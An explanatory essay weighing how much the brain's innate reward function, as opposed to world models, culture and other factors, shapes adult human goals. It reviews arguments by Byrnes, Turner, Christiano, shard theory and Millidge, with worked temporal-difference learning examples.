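# How far the brain's innate reward function shapes the goals people pursue

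## What is claimed, and what the words mean

The human brain learns during life partly from internal signals that mark some things as good and others as bad. Eating when hungry and being in friendly company tend to produce good signals, while pain and shame produce bad ones. The brain's reward function is the rule that turns its current state into such a signal. Genes largely set this rule, and its components, such as hunger, the avoidance of pain or the wish for approval, are called innate drives. Some adults strongly want things that no infant wants, such as to play the cello for a living or to sit on the town council. Psychologists, neuroscientists and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how much such goals trace back to the reward function and how much to everything else in a person's brain and life.

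A short 2022 exchange in the comments under an essay about AI illustrates the disagreement. The essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), argued that a machine that learns from rewards would probably not end up caring about reward itself. Turner based this partly on people. He thought that they learn from reward signals in the brain, but that most of them come to care about things like dogs and don't want to spend their lives triggering the signal.

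Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, argued that people's failure to chase reward tells us little about machines that are pure reward learners. Humans do not look like pure reward learners, he wrote, and a lot of other things seem to be going on in their brains. He called the opposite view a conjecture at best, and a contrarian one within psychology and cognitive science. He also found it odd because natural selection favoured minds that left descendants, and he saw no reason why the best mind for that should be only a reward learner, even if it contained one.

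Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns and what that implies for AI, answered by asking what "pure" meant. The code for an artificial agent that learns from reward and also plans will contain a model of the world that learns by prediction, a part that computes the reward, parts that estimate how good situations are, and other code for starting the system up and moving information around. Despite all these parts, Byrnes would still call it a reinforcement-learning agent. He proposed that the brain works very roughly like this. He accepted the word "conjecture", and said he was sure that the psychologist Steven Pinker would object. He also granted that genes specify some circuits in detail without learning, such as the one in the brainstem that regulates heart rate.

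Christiano replied that the other things in the brain seem to have a massive effect on the goals he pursues. He thought the theory that human preferences come entirely from learning on an innate reward had no real evidence behind it and made many bad predictions, for example about the fear of death and the wish for one's children to succeed. A limited theory, with reward learning as one ingredient among others, seemed more solid to him. Byrnes then stated his own position, that the human reward function has "an outsized impact" on the goals people end up pursuing, though it is "not literally the only thing that matters".

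These are three claims of different strength. The strongest, the total claim, is that all human desires come from learning on innate reward. Byrnes makes the outsized claim, that innate reward has far more influence than its share of the machinery would suggest, or more than other things do (he did not say which). The modest claim is that reward is one influence among many. One well-documented desire that reward learning could not have produced would refute the total claim. The modest claim is very hard to refute, since it is false only if reward makes no difference to goals. Neither man defended the total claim, and both accept the modest one. Two causes can both have a massive effect on the same outcome, as a ship's engine and rudder do on where it lands, so the two men may contradict each other less on the outsized claim than they seem to.

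Part of the disagreement is also over what counts as part of a reinforcement learner. Byrnes includes the learned picture of the world and the planning machinery, while Christiano seems to treat at least some of these as separate. Somebody could agree with Byrnes that the brain is entirely a reinforcement learner and still deny that its reward function determines most goals, because the reward function is only one part of such a learner. Turner told Christiano that he was not claiming people are pure reward learners. He added that complicated behaviour does not imply a complicated learning rule, since GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is far more complex than the procedure that trained it. That seems right, but it only answers an objection and does not show that the brain's learning rule is simple, or that reward is the part of it that matters most for goals.

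### Learning from reward

Psychologists used the term reinforcement learning before computer scientists adopted it. The psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect says that an action with a satisfying result becomes more likely when the same situation recurs. In the textbook definition that Turner quotes, the learner works out which action to take in which situation to get as much of a numerical reward signal as it can. Turner gives the example of someone who goes for pizza with friends and takes a bite, and the taste releases reward in the brain. Some process must then work out which of the preceding thoughts and decisions led to the bite (that the shop was nearby, that the friends would be fun, that now was the moment to take out a wallet) and make those more likely in similar situations. Computer scientists call this credit assignment.

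The standard way to do it uses a running estimate of how good each situation is. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gives the usual definitions. The value of a situation is the total reward that the learner can expect from there onwards, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, fixes how much less. Learning then runs on the reward prediction error, written δ (delta):

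δ = r + γ V(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the reward that arrives now, V(current state) is the value the learner had assigned to the present situation, and V(next state) is the value it assigns to the next one. If δ is positive, things turned out better than the learner estimated, and it raises V(current state) by a fraction of δ. If δ is negative, it lowers V(current state).

Suppose a child starts visiting a new friend. Each visit has three stages: the car ride, the friend's hallway, and play. Only play brings a reward, which is 10, and the visit ends after it with no further reward. Let γ be 0.9, let all values start at zero, and let the child correct each estimate by half of δ.

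On the first visit, δ is 0 in the car and the hallway because the child expects no reward and gets none. At play, δ = 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10, so the value of play rises to 5. On the second visit, the hallway still brings no reward of its own, but it leads to play, which now has a value of 5. There, δ = 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the hallway's value rises to 2.25. At play, δ is now only 5, since the child expected 5 of the 10. On the third visit, δ is positive in the car for the first time, at 0 + 0.9 × 2.25 − 0, or about 2.03.

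| Values after | Car ride | Hallway | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 visit | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 visits | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 visits | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| many visits | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

After many visits, every δ is zero. The child now values the friend's house, and even the drive there, although neither has ever produced any reward. If the friend is away one day, the hallway leads to no reward, so δ there is 0 + 0 − 9 = −9, a sharp disappointment, and the hallway's value drops to 4.5.

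As Gershman notes, researchers think that certain brain cells that release the chemical dopamine signal prediction errors, which makes the activity of these cells a candidate for δ. Byrnes, replying to a reader of his later essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, said it is controversial whether the brain as a whole does reinforcement learning, and attributed much of the controversy to definitions. The brain does reinforcement learning if the term covers anything that obeys the law of effect, but not if it covers only the algorithms that AI researchers currently publish under that name.

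Even on the most generous reading, reward cannot train everything. The child also has to learn what the friend's street looks like and that Saturday follows Friday. These facts belong to the world model, the learned picture of how things are and what follows from what, which should not be biased towards what is pleasant. The essay *Reward Is Not Enough* gives the example of Ned, who hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a spider. If the bad signal that followed trained every part of his brain in the same way, Ned would become less likely to open his eyes at that sound, and his visual system would become worse at recognising spiders. According to the essay, low-level sensory processing seems to learn by prediction alone, with no direct role for reward.

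### Reward, value, goal and pleasure

In the example, reward is the 10 that arrives during play, and value is the 9 that the child has learned to attach to the hallway. Everyday speech and some theories of motivation do not separate the two. The conference poster *AI Alignment and Human Reward* illustrates the distinction with examples. Food, sex and some social interactions have a positive weight in a normal human reward function, and injury and illness have a negative one. Ice cream, books, sports and specific friendships are not rewards on this account, because people must learn to value them. A toddler enjoys ice cream without being taught to, but is presumably responding to its sweetness and fat, and has to learn that ice cream provides them.

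A goal, unlike a reward, is an outcome that a person represents and acts to bring about. The child in the car wants to get to the friend's house. She may not know that her brain computes a reward, and the formula doesn't require her to, so a learner need not seek reward itself. Gershman uses a more technical notion, in which an agent picks some state of the world as its goal and then receives a reward of 1 when it reaches that state and 0 otherwise. He means this as a model of how people choose their own goals. In the standard theory, the learner is given its goal from outside. Because Gershman's reward depends on the agent's choice, it is not part of the innate reward function, even though the same mathematics may apply to both.

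Turner says in a footnote that he does not know how pleasure relates to reward prediction error in the brain, but he doubts that they are the same. He also thinks that most people, unless they were really hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, so feelings seem to be among the things people want. There is some evidence that mood follows δ more than r. Gershman cites a 2014 study by Rutledge and colleagues in which people's recent prediction errors in a gambling task strongly predicted how well they said they felt from moment to moment. If that holds outside gambling, the child should be more elated in the hallway on her third visit, when δ is 4.5, than on her hundredth, when δ is zero and she values the place twice as much. How much someone enjoys a thing would then be a poor guide to how firmly they will pursue it.

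External rewards, such as a sticker on a chart, a bonus or a round of applause, are not reward in this sense. They train somebody only if that person's own reward function responds to them, or if the person has already learned to value them. The neuroscientist Eli Sennesh dislikes the phrase "reinforcement learning" for brains partly because it suggests that reward is something in the environment. Reward also depends on the state of the body. The same reward function makes bread much more rewarding to a hungry person than to a full one, because hunger is one of its inputs. A meal therefore changes how rewarding bread is without changing the reward function. Changing the function would mean altering the rule itself, so that food no longer registered as good even to a hungry person.

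The last confusion, which came up in the 2022 exchange, is between the brain's reward function and what evolution selects for. Turner had pointed out that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of one's genes one's own children and those of one's relatives carry) but did not produce creatures that aim at it. Christiano thought people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that more selection would strengthen it. Byrnes asked what fitness had to do with the matter, since the reward function that operates within a lifetime is, as he put it, some complicated thing involving hunger and sex and friendship.

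Byrnes seems right about this. Natural selection shaped the reward function over many generations, according to who had surviving descendants. The reward function then trains each brain over a single life (within-lifetime learning), using only what that brain can detect at the time, which doesn't include how many great-grandchildren the person will have. A couple who use contraception get whatever reward sex brings without adding to their fitness, and no prediction error corrects their behaviour. So people's failure to maximise their offspring is not evidence for or against the outsized claim.

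### What "outsized" could mean

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes the reward function as a tiny part of an AI system's source code that has a massive influence on what the system ends up doing. For example, AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by practice, becomes very good at winning when it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Swapping the signs makes it very good at losing, so it masters what Byrnes calls Anti-Reversi instead of Reversi. He compares this part of the code to the human reward function, which he places mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

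The example shows that the reward function has a large influence. To show that its influence is outsized, we also need to see what happens when the reward stays at +1 for winning and something else changes. If the network were somewhat smaller, AlphaZero would probably pursue the same aim but play less well. If the rules for capturing pieces were different, it would become expert at a different game, just as it did when the signs of the reward changed. In AlphaZero's case, the reward function has more influence than the size of the network, but the rules of the game may have about as much.

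The same two-way test can define "outsized" for people. We would change a person's reward function, hold everything else fixed, and measure how far their goals move. Then we would restore the reward function, change something else, and measure again. That could be the person's family, language or century, or an innate prior, which is a starting bias in what the brain notices or believes before any reward has arrived. Genes set innate priors as well as the reward function, so a goal can have genetic roots without coming from reward. Everything else should be fixed only at the start, because later differences caused by the change in reward count among its effects. For example, a child who finds company unrewarding will meet fewer people and learn less about them.

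No one can run this test in full on people, and it is complicated even as a thought experiment, as the example of the child and her friend shows. Halving the reward of play from 10 to 5 lowers the long-run value of the car ride from 8.1 to 4.05. If the reward stays at 10 but the friend is home only every other time, the value also settles around 4.05. If play brings no reward or the friend is never home, changing the other factor makes no difference. The two causes multiply, so no fixed percentage of the child's wanting belongs to reward or to circumstance. One can only say which of two particular changes moves the goal further, and that depends on how big the changes are and where they start from. Swapping the signs of rewards is about as drastic a change as a reward function can undergo, so comparing it with a move to the next town would bias the result toward reward.

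The effect of a change to the reward function also depends on when it happens. Suppose that play stops being rewarding after many visits. On the next visit, only the value of play falls, from 10 to 5. By the arithmetic above, the car ride keeps its full value of 8.1 for the first two visits after the change and starts to drop only on the third. (A child who uses her world model to think ahead would adjust sooner.) A change to the reward function of an adult, who has decades of learned values, may therefore have much less effect at first than the same change would have had at birth.

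The answer also depends on whether the question is about what people want or how their wants differ. If nearly everyone has much the same hunger drive, hunger will explain almost none of the differences between people's goals, yet removing it would change all of their lives. A reader of Byrnes's essay made a related point about driving, which Byrnes had used to show how fast people learn compared with machines. The reader attributed most of that gap to earlier learning (and to evolution), and to roads and rules that people had redesigned for human drivers over many years. A new immigrant who speaks no English has to learn English or Welsh before passing the British theory test, whatever their reward function. This concerns skill more than goals, so it does not count directly against the outsized claim, but it shows how easily a difference that seems to come from reward can have another cause.

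The largest complication is how finely one describes the goal. If the reward of play is −3, the car ride's long-run value becomes about −2.4, and this child will try to get out of going. If other children's company affects her the same way, she will try to avoid them too, and will no longer have the broad goal of company. Suppose instead that the reward is 10 again, but her family moves to another town before she ever meets her friend. She will probably want company as much as she otherwise would have, but she will look for it at a different house, so only her specific goal changes. Reward therefore has more effect on whether she seeks friends at all, and circumstance has more effect on which friends she seeks. The drives that Byrnes listed are broad, and the AI poster likewise treats some social interaction as a reward and a specific friendship as something learned. On this reading, Byrnes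 could be right about why people want standing among their fellows, yet explain little about why one of them seeks it through chess and another through the church.

The claim that innate reward has an outsized influence on people's goals stops predicting anything if we stretch broad goals, such as approval, to fit every counterexample after the fact. For example, if a monk gives up food, sex and company, someone can always reply that he did it for approval, or for the approval he imagines from God. A fair test has to name the drive and the kind of goal it should affect before anyone looks at the results.

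## The argument that innate reward shapes adult goals

Byrnes bases his case that innate reward has an outsized influence on adult goals on a model of the whole brain, which he first published in 2022 and revised in January 2026. Neuroscientists have no consensus on how the brain makes decisions, so he presents the model's account of decision-making as what he currently believes. In 2025 he added a drive for approval to explain how such a brain could come to hold long-term and moral goals. Turner and Quintin Pope, a computer scientist, reached a partly similar view by asking what genes can specify.

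### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain according to whether a part has to learn its job. He estimates that more than 90% of it by volume starts life with connections of random strength, so its first outputs are useless to the infant. He calls this part the Learning Subsystem, and it includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Its learning rules and general layout are innate, but its content comes from experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Its circuits, which genes specify in some detail, run reflexes, release hormones and compute reward. Some of them work without the Learning Subsystem. For example, a brainstem circuit in mice detects a dark shape expanding overhead, such as a diving bird, and makes the mouse run.

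Byrnes compares brains across species as evidence that intelligence depends on learning. The telencephalon, a region that largely overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of a human brain, 79% of a chimpanzee's, 45% of a crocodile's and 22% of a frog's. This suggests that flexible behaviour needs a lot of learning machinery. His argument also depends on that machinery starting out empty, which the comparison doesn't show and which remains a conjecture.

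Byrnes also uses squirrels to explain why the division matters for goals. The cortex of a squirrel and that of a human may learn in roughly the same way, yet squirrels bury nuts and humans seek status. He thinks this is mainly because their brainstems reward different things, though he calls this picture oversimplified. Squirrels also differ from humans in ways other than reward. They have a far smaller cortex, no language and a different social life.

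In Byrnes's model, a decision begins when the cortex settles on a thought. Suppose a woman at her desk thinks of eating a sweet. Her senses and her world model limit which thoughts she can have, so she cannot, for example, make herself see a cat on the desk. Learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, then assess the thought. One estimates how likely she is to taste sugar soon, another how likely she is to cry, and another how good the thought is overall. Hardwired circuits combine these estimates with signals such as hunger and pain to produce what Byrnes calls valence, a measure of how good or bad the thought is. If the valence is good, the thought persists and she reaches for the sweet. If it is bad, another thought replaces it, such as waiting for lunch. Whatever happens next trains the predictors, and thoughts that had good valence become more likely to return.

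The predictors matter because the hardwired circuits have no direct access to what a person is thinking about. Byrnes gives the example of thinking about kittens shivering in the rain. At first, the predictor for crying is useless. Each time the person cries, a signal from the brainstem corrects the predictor, which strengthens its links to whatever was active in the cortex just before. Eventually, just thinking of the kittens can make the person cry, although no gene encodes anything about kittens.

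In this model, the hardwired circuits often use the learned estimate of how good a thought is, but they override it when they have other information, such as pain or the sight of a snake. A reader asked whether all the information that guides thinking comes from the learned part of the brain when the circuits use that estimate, and Byrnes answered that it basically does. Learned values may therefore mainly guide an adult's thinking from moment to moment, and innate reward would then have much of its influence through having trained them.

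The Steering Subsystem can also shape goals without reward. Newborns turn towards faces, and Byrnes thinks a brainstem mechanism forces their attention there. By the definitions above, this is an innate prior, because it changes what the infant notices rather than how good it feels. So evidence that the hypothalamus and brainstem shape people's goals doesn't by itself show that reward does.

In June 2026, Byrnes rewrote his argument that even lofty goals depend on innate drives. He imagines someone on hunger strike for freedom and asks why this person cares about freedom and not about ironing creases out of banknotes. If the answer is that freedom leads to some further good, the same question applies to that good. Byrnes thinks the questions can only stop at something that simply feels good or bad, and that this feeling has to come from an innate drive. He adds that MuZero, a program that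 learns to play games, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start fighting for justice.

The chain of questions shows that some wants rest on no further reason, but not that those wants are innate. A man may love the town he grew up in for no further reason, though he wasn't born with that love. Byrnes could reply that it grew out of earlier rewards, such as friends and warm meals, and the MuZero example gives him some support. But that example only shows that a learner of this kind needs some reward to develop any goals, not that the reward determines which goals it develops.

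### What genes can point at

Christiano had named the fear of death as something that reward learning predicts badly. A few months earlier, Turner had argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes could hardly install this fear directly either. Genes can specify a circuit that responds to certain cells in the retina, because those cells lie in predictable places, and such a circuit could release reward at the sight of a cute face. But a child has to learn the concept of death, perhaps from a dead pet and a grandparent's funeral. Turner thinks the brain cells that come to hold this concept probably can't be predicted, so genes cannot wire a fear circuit to them in advance. The same would apply to a mother's concept of her own child, or to the thought that somebody is cheating. Genes would then have to influence such desires indirectly, through simple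 signals and the settings of the learning process.

A mother could still come to love her child this way. Her genes might make a baby's face and smile rewarding, and credit assignment would attach value to the particular baby who keeps providing them. This would also fit with adoptive parents' love for their children, who give the same signals. Wanting the child to do well at university, Christiano's other example, is further removed from these rewards, and Turner's argument doesn't explain how parents come to want it.

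Parts of the argument are well supported. The brainstem has its own visual processing, in the superior colliculus, separate from the visual cortex. Turner points out that people who are blind from birth develop a very different layout of functions in the cortex. If genes made people care about others by wiring a circuit to a fixed spot where the concept of a person should form, the circuit would be wired to the wrong place in blind people, and they would care less about others. Turner assumes that they don't. The claim that the cortex starts out random is less certain. Turner says only that it probably does, though he thinks his conclusion could hold without this assumption.

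The weakest step is the inference that genes cannot reach a concept because they cannot specify where it will form. One critic suggested that genes might encode a few compressed images of trees and, once the brain had developed, link a circuit to whichever cell responded to them most strongly. He didn't think this happens, but it shows that genes could link a circuit to a concept by using examples of it instead of its location.

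Newly hatched chicks do something similar, as a commenter on Turner's essay described. They follow large moving things that stay nearby. These are normally their parents, so the chicks learn to recognise them and later follow only them. If a human or a glider is there instead at the critical time, a chick may attach itself to that. The commenter thought that attraction, jealousy and empathy could develop in the same way, each starting from a crude signal that usually goes with the right thing. Turner replied that imprinting starts from something the chick can see, so it does not solve the problem of reaching an abstract concept. He asked what visible signal could pick out cheating reliably enough to explain why people care so much about punishing it.

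Another commenter argued that animals had complex systems for regulating the body long before they had a cortex. On this view, the thought of a dangerous man with a weapon sets off evolutionarily old fear responses in the body. Because the learned parts of the brain also learn to predict the body's state, their concepts become tied to these responses as they form. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but he doubted that anyone knows it gives genes access to abstract ideas. Byrnes's predictor for crying works on much the same principle. The principle seems a plausible answer to Turner's problem, but neither proposal is evidence that the brain actually works this way.

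In 2022, Turner put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at about 8%, then at 3%. He raised it to 30% in October 2024 because of gradient routing, a new technique that can confine what an artificial network learns about a subject to a chosen part of the network. The technique suggested to him that genes might do something similar, but it provided no new evidence about brains.

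If Turner is broadly right, people are not born with desires aimed directly at abstract things, which rules out one alternative to reward learning. But simple inborn signals can also work by directing attention. A commenter on Turner's essay noted that psychologists used to think humans had a hardwired fear of snakes and spiders. The commenter said more recent work suggests that people are born inclined to look at such shapes, which makes the fear easier to learn.

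Simple reward signals also leave much of the detail in people's goals to experience. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* (2022), a critique of Pope and Turner's theory, guessed that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. If that is even roughly right, most of the detail in what people want comes from somewhere other than the reward function. A short rule can still have large effects, as AlphaZero's does, so the estimate is compatible with Byrnes's claim about broad goals, but it doesn't support extending that claim to specific ones.

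### Trained by reward without wanting it

In September 2022, Pope and Turner published shard theory. A shard is a learned influence on a person's decisions that becomes active in certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner worked, gives the example of someone for whom seeing a friend smile triggers reward. Credit assignment then strengthens thoughts such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. After many such occasions, the person has a friendship shard, which favours plans that involve friends.

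A longer account, Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), begins with a baby who happens to get a lollipop into his mouth. The sugar triggers reward. Udell supposes that the brain then strengthens whatever was active in the last 30 seconds but inactive just before then. This crude rule also strengthens random twitches, which fade because they don't reliably lead to sugar. Reaching for a bright red disc like the lollipop lasts because it does lead to sugar reliably. If crying brings a lollipop close enough to grab, crying becomes stronger too. Over time, the baby comes to value many things that tend to go with reward.

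Like the child on her way to her friend's house, the baby can learn all this without wanting reward itself. An adult may know about reward and still turn it down. Udell's example is heroin, which many people refuse even though they know it would be intensely rewarding.

Suppose, using made-up numbers and the learning rule from the previous section, that a woman has learned to value an evening with her family at 6. She has never taken heroin, so its learned value is 0, but a dose would bring a reward of 50. One dose would therefore produce a prediction error of 50, and if she corrects her estimate by half the error, the value of heroin would rise to 25. She might then choose the drug over her family. But she has to decide before the dose, with the values she has now. She knows about addiction from other people, and her present values make the thought of neglecting her children horrible. So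 she refuses, which in reinforcement learning terms is a deliberate choice not to explore. She never receives the reward of 50 and never learns to want the drug.

Udell goes too far in thinking that such refusals make no sense if reward is what people are trying to get. Addicts often end up ill and poor, so someone who wanted as much reward as possible over a lifetime might still refuse heroin. In a better example of Udell's, a student who dislikes her own egotism turns down a place at a leading law school because she expects it to make her worse. She might well have enjoyed being a rich and egotistical lawyer, so going could have brought her more reward over her lifetime. The example is invented, though, so it isn't evidence of how often real people choose this way.

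These refusals are compatible with a strong influence of reward. In the heroin example, the woman refuses for the sake of her family, whom she values partly because of past rewards. If she had always found company unpleasant, she might have had much less to protect. But her reward function alone doesn't determine her goals. Two sisters with identical reward functions may want very different things by thirty if one of them tries heroin at sixteen, before anyone has told her about addiction. Because people keep learning as adults, the order in which they encounter rewards can continue to affect their goals.

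Udell admitted that shard theory has trouble explaining how people get better with age at recognizing their past mistakes, sometimes years later and without any new punishment. A crude rule that strengthens the last 30 seconds of activity cannot explain this, and Udell had no good alternative. He also thought the theory as a whole would probably not work out. Byrnes's model may explain how people learn from old mistakes, because it lets reward depend on what a person is thinking. A man who remembers an unkind remark he made ten years ago may feel bad, and that feeling can train him now.

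### Approval Reward

Byrnes has a different objection to shard theory. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he asks why people so often act kindly and follow rules when ruthless planning might get them more of what they want. He finds the existing explanations, including shard theory, wrong or too vague, and attributes this behavior to a component of the reward function that he calls Approval Reward.

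According to Byrnes's *Social drives 2* (2025), people feel good when friends, or people they admire, seem to have positive feelings about them or their actions, and bad when those feelings seem negative. Merely imagining the reaction produces a fainter version of the same reward. Byrnes suspects that people think about how they look to others very often, which he guesses could be 10,000 times a day, and get a little reward each time.

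This drive is supposed to make people seek credit, avoid blame and want status. It is also supposed to make them follow the norms of those they look up to, which would explain why thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds rather than forty-year-olds. Because imagined approval counts, people may follow a norm even when nobody could find out.

Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain long-term goals. His example is someone who saves money for three months to buy a car. He thinks that saving is usually pleasant overall from the start, even though it looks like accepting something unpleasant now for a reward later. It is pleasant because she is proud of it, and she tells her friends how much she has put away, or imagines telling them.

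Suppose that each deposit means she forgoes pleasures worth 2, and that the pride is worth 3. The reward on the day of the first deposit is then 3 − 2 = 1. If she expected no reward, her prediction error is positive, and saving becomes more attractive long before she has a car. Without the pride, the reward is −2, and the expected value of the car has to offset it. A reward of 10 in 90 days is worth less than 0.001 today if the discount factor is 0.9 per day, and about 4 if it is 0.99. She has also never bought a car, so the value of owning one cannot have spread back to the act of saving, the way the value of play did over the child's repeated visits.

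Byrnes makes the same point about an eighteen-year-old who plans to become a doctor in fifteen years. She has never been a doctor, so she can't have learned to sign up for a chemistry class from the rewards of being one. Something must make the class attractive now, and Byrnes claims it is almost always Approval Reward.

"Almost always" seems too strong. Byrnes's own rule, added to an earlier essay in May 2025, is that people do something either because reward has regularly followed it within about a second or because they consciously have a further end in mind, as when someone goes upstairs to fetch a sweater. The car can be such an end for the saver. She may enjoy picturing herself driving to the coast with no admirer in the scene. We would expect her to keep saving whether pride or this daydream motivates her. To tell the two explanations apart, we would have to look at people who save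 in secret for something their friends would laugh at. If Byrnes is right, they should give up more often than other savers, but the test works only if we settle in advance whose approval they care about.

Byrnes offers one observation in support of his view, about people who take highly paid jobs in order to give the money to charity. He writes that most people used to assume that anyone who claimed to do this was lying and really wanted the status and perks. The practice became more common once there was a community that admired it. Approval Reward would predict this, but a community also spreads the idea and the arguments for it, so the observation is weak evidence.

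Moral goals come from approval more indirectly. According to *Social drives 2*, when people think about themselves, they tend to see themselves as others would. A wish that others admire therefore feels good to have, and people come to regard it as what they really want. Byrnes imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers and look down on readers, she will regard walking as her true wish and reading as a bad habit. If they admire readers, she will think the reverse. On this account, the hunger striker's wish for freedom has an advantage over his hunger, because planning how to resist food requires him to think about himself, which brings in pride.

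A reader objected that approval might explain why people follow norms but not why they started punishing those who break them. Someone who had never seen such punishment would have no reason to expect it to win approval. Byrnes replied that people first get angry with each other for ordinary reasons, such as when one sister wants sushi, the other wants pizza, and their parents can pick only one. Everyone learns from this that anger at a person is a sign of disliking what that person does. Someone who wants to impress an admirer of honesty can then do so by getting angry at liars. The reader found this plausible, but Byrnes said he had not worked out in detail how a disagreement turns a friend into an enemy, and the explanation depends on that step.

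The Approval Reward hypothesis can also explain away counterexamples too easily. Byrnes thinks that people who believe they are rebelling against norms are almost certainly following norms from somewhere else, perhaps those of a film character. He also says that what people come to care about for the sake of approval is partly arbitrary and hard to predict. Whether a teenager takes up skateboarding or Latin, for example, may depend on which older teenagers he admires. It is also unclear whether copying them depends on reward at all.

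### How much of the circuit is hypothetical

Approval Reward needs a hardwired circuit that responds to what other people feel. Turner's problem applies here too, because knowing that someone is impressed or has just insulted you depends on the learned world model. Byrnes's preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) proposes a solution that combines simple visual detection in the superior colliculus, learned prediction in the amygdala, and brainstem signals that direct attention and adjust how fast other parts learn. Byrnes writes that neuroscience research supports many of these ideas, but he calls the whole proposal a sketch.

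He centres his account on a "compassion / spite circuit" in the hypothalamus and brainstem. *Social drives 1* divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward. Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward apply to people one regards as friends, while Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward apply to enemies. Bodily arousal strengthens the response, which is why approval from an important person should be more rewarding.

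The groups of brain cells in this circuit are hypothetical. Byrnes guesses that one group is active when a person thinks of someone as a friend, that another is active when they think of someone as an enemy, and that each inhibits the other. He bases this on how the brain handles hunger, where one known group of cells is active in hungry animals and a neighbouring group in full ones. In a comment on *Social drives 2*, he says that as far as he knows nobody has found the friend and enemy cells. He expects them to be among the hundreds of small groups in the hypothalamus that researchers have yet to study, especially in humans.

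The claim that one circuit produces both sympathy and the wish for approval is also a guess. Byrnes finds it elegant but concedes that there could just as well have been two, three or seven circuits. One reader reported feeling almost no concern for others and almost no guilt, but being extremely sensitive to what people thought of her. If one circuit produced both sympathy and the wish for approval, we would expect them to be weak or strong together. Byrnes suggested that she might feel concern and guilt without noticing, which she thought was only part of the explanation. A single self-report cannot settle this, but larger studies could look for the same pattern.

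The explanation of long-term goals depends most on the claim that imagined approval produces real reward. Thoughts can clearly set off some innate reactions, such as tears or a blush. It is harder to establish whether they also set off the signal that trains the brain. If they don't, someone who saves money without telling anyone gets no immediate reward from Approval Reward, and Byrnes needs another explanation for why that person keeps saving.

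## Rival accounts of where goals come from, and what each predicts

Christiano didn't say which details of the fear of death, or of the wish for one's children to succeed, he thought a pure reward account got wrong. One difficulty is that nobody learns from having died, so no prediction error can teach a person that death is bad. Similarly, a dying father who saves for his daughter's education won't be there when she graduates. The child in the earlier example, by contrast, came to value the car ride because a reward arrived at the end of it.

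His more general argument, that there was no reason for natural selection to use reward alone, is easier to spell out. If a ready-made fear or an attachment that needed no training helped people survive and have children, selection would have favoured it. This makes a brain that runs entirely on reward learning unlikely, but it doesn't show how much else shapes people's goals. Selection can only keep what genes can build, and if Turner is right, genes can't build a ready-made fear of death.

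### Replies to the counterexamples

Byrnes pointed out in the same exchange that a learner that tried everything would eventually drop an anvil on its head. A workable learner therefore has to use foresight to decide what to try. A woman with a good world model knows that dead people don't eat or see their friends. Suppose she values her expected future at 50 and being dead at 0. She would then rate a plan that would kill her 50 points lower than one that wouldn't, although she has never had a prediction error about death.

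This account explains why people avoid death, but only as the loss of other good things. If that were the only reason, people would fear death less as their prospects got worse, and someone with nothing to look forward to wouldn't mind dying. Many such people still seem afraid. They may fear pain or suffocation, which innate drives could explain, so this evidence isn't decisive.

The father's example is a problem mainly for the view that people seek reward itself, a view *Reward is not the optimization target* rejects. If years of smiles and hugs have attached value to the idea of his daughter doing well, he can act on that value even though no further reward will come. Byrnes could add that the father feels proud today when he imagines what she will think of him.

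A harder case is a father whose teenage daughter has slammed doors at him for three years. Suppose he valued evenings with her at 10, and each one now brings a reward of −2. If he corrects his estimate by half the error each time, it falls to 4, then 1, then −0.5, so after three evenings he should prefer to be elsewhere. Perhaps he does, but he will probably still want her to get into university. Real learning is likely to be slower, and enjoying her company isn't the same as wanting her to succeed, but a reward account still has to explain why his wish for her success outlasts his enjoyment of her company.

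One reader replied to Christiano that people behave much like reward learners, as long as the rewards include their children's success, staying alive, status and novelty. This accounts for both counterexamples by adding the goals in them to the reward function, but it doesn't explain why we should believe those rewards are there. Another reader, defending shard theory, said it gives an "outsized role" to learning by prediction, because prediction determines which concepts a person has when rewards arrive. For example, the father can't want his daughter to go to university until he knows what a university is.

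### Values learned from other people

The father may also have learned from other people that good parents want their children to do well. Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks human values are mainly concepts people absorb from language and culture, and are only loosely connected to innate drives. He calls the proposal speculative and expects many details to be wrong.

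In Millidge's model, the cortex learns to predict what a person sees and hears, including what other people say. As in a language model, concepts that appear in similar contexts get similar representations. Parents and teachers talk constantly about what is fair or shameful, so a child forms these concepts just by learning to predict what they say. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum, learn from innate rewards. These rewards are strong when someone is hungry or cold, but he thinks they become sparse once a person has food and shelter, and then do not determine most choices.

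Culture can settle those choices in two ways. First, the front of the brain can plan by starting from a concept, such as what a good neighbour would do, and using the world model to fill in the rest, which needs no reward. Second, the cortex sends signals to the regions that release dopamine, so learned concepts can affect the reward signal. For example, people are afraid of a real snake but not of a photograph of one, which Millidge attributes to the cortex overriding a cruder fear response. If the concept of honesty can raise the reward signal in a similar way, honest acts will bring reward, and people will in effect train themselves to be honest.

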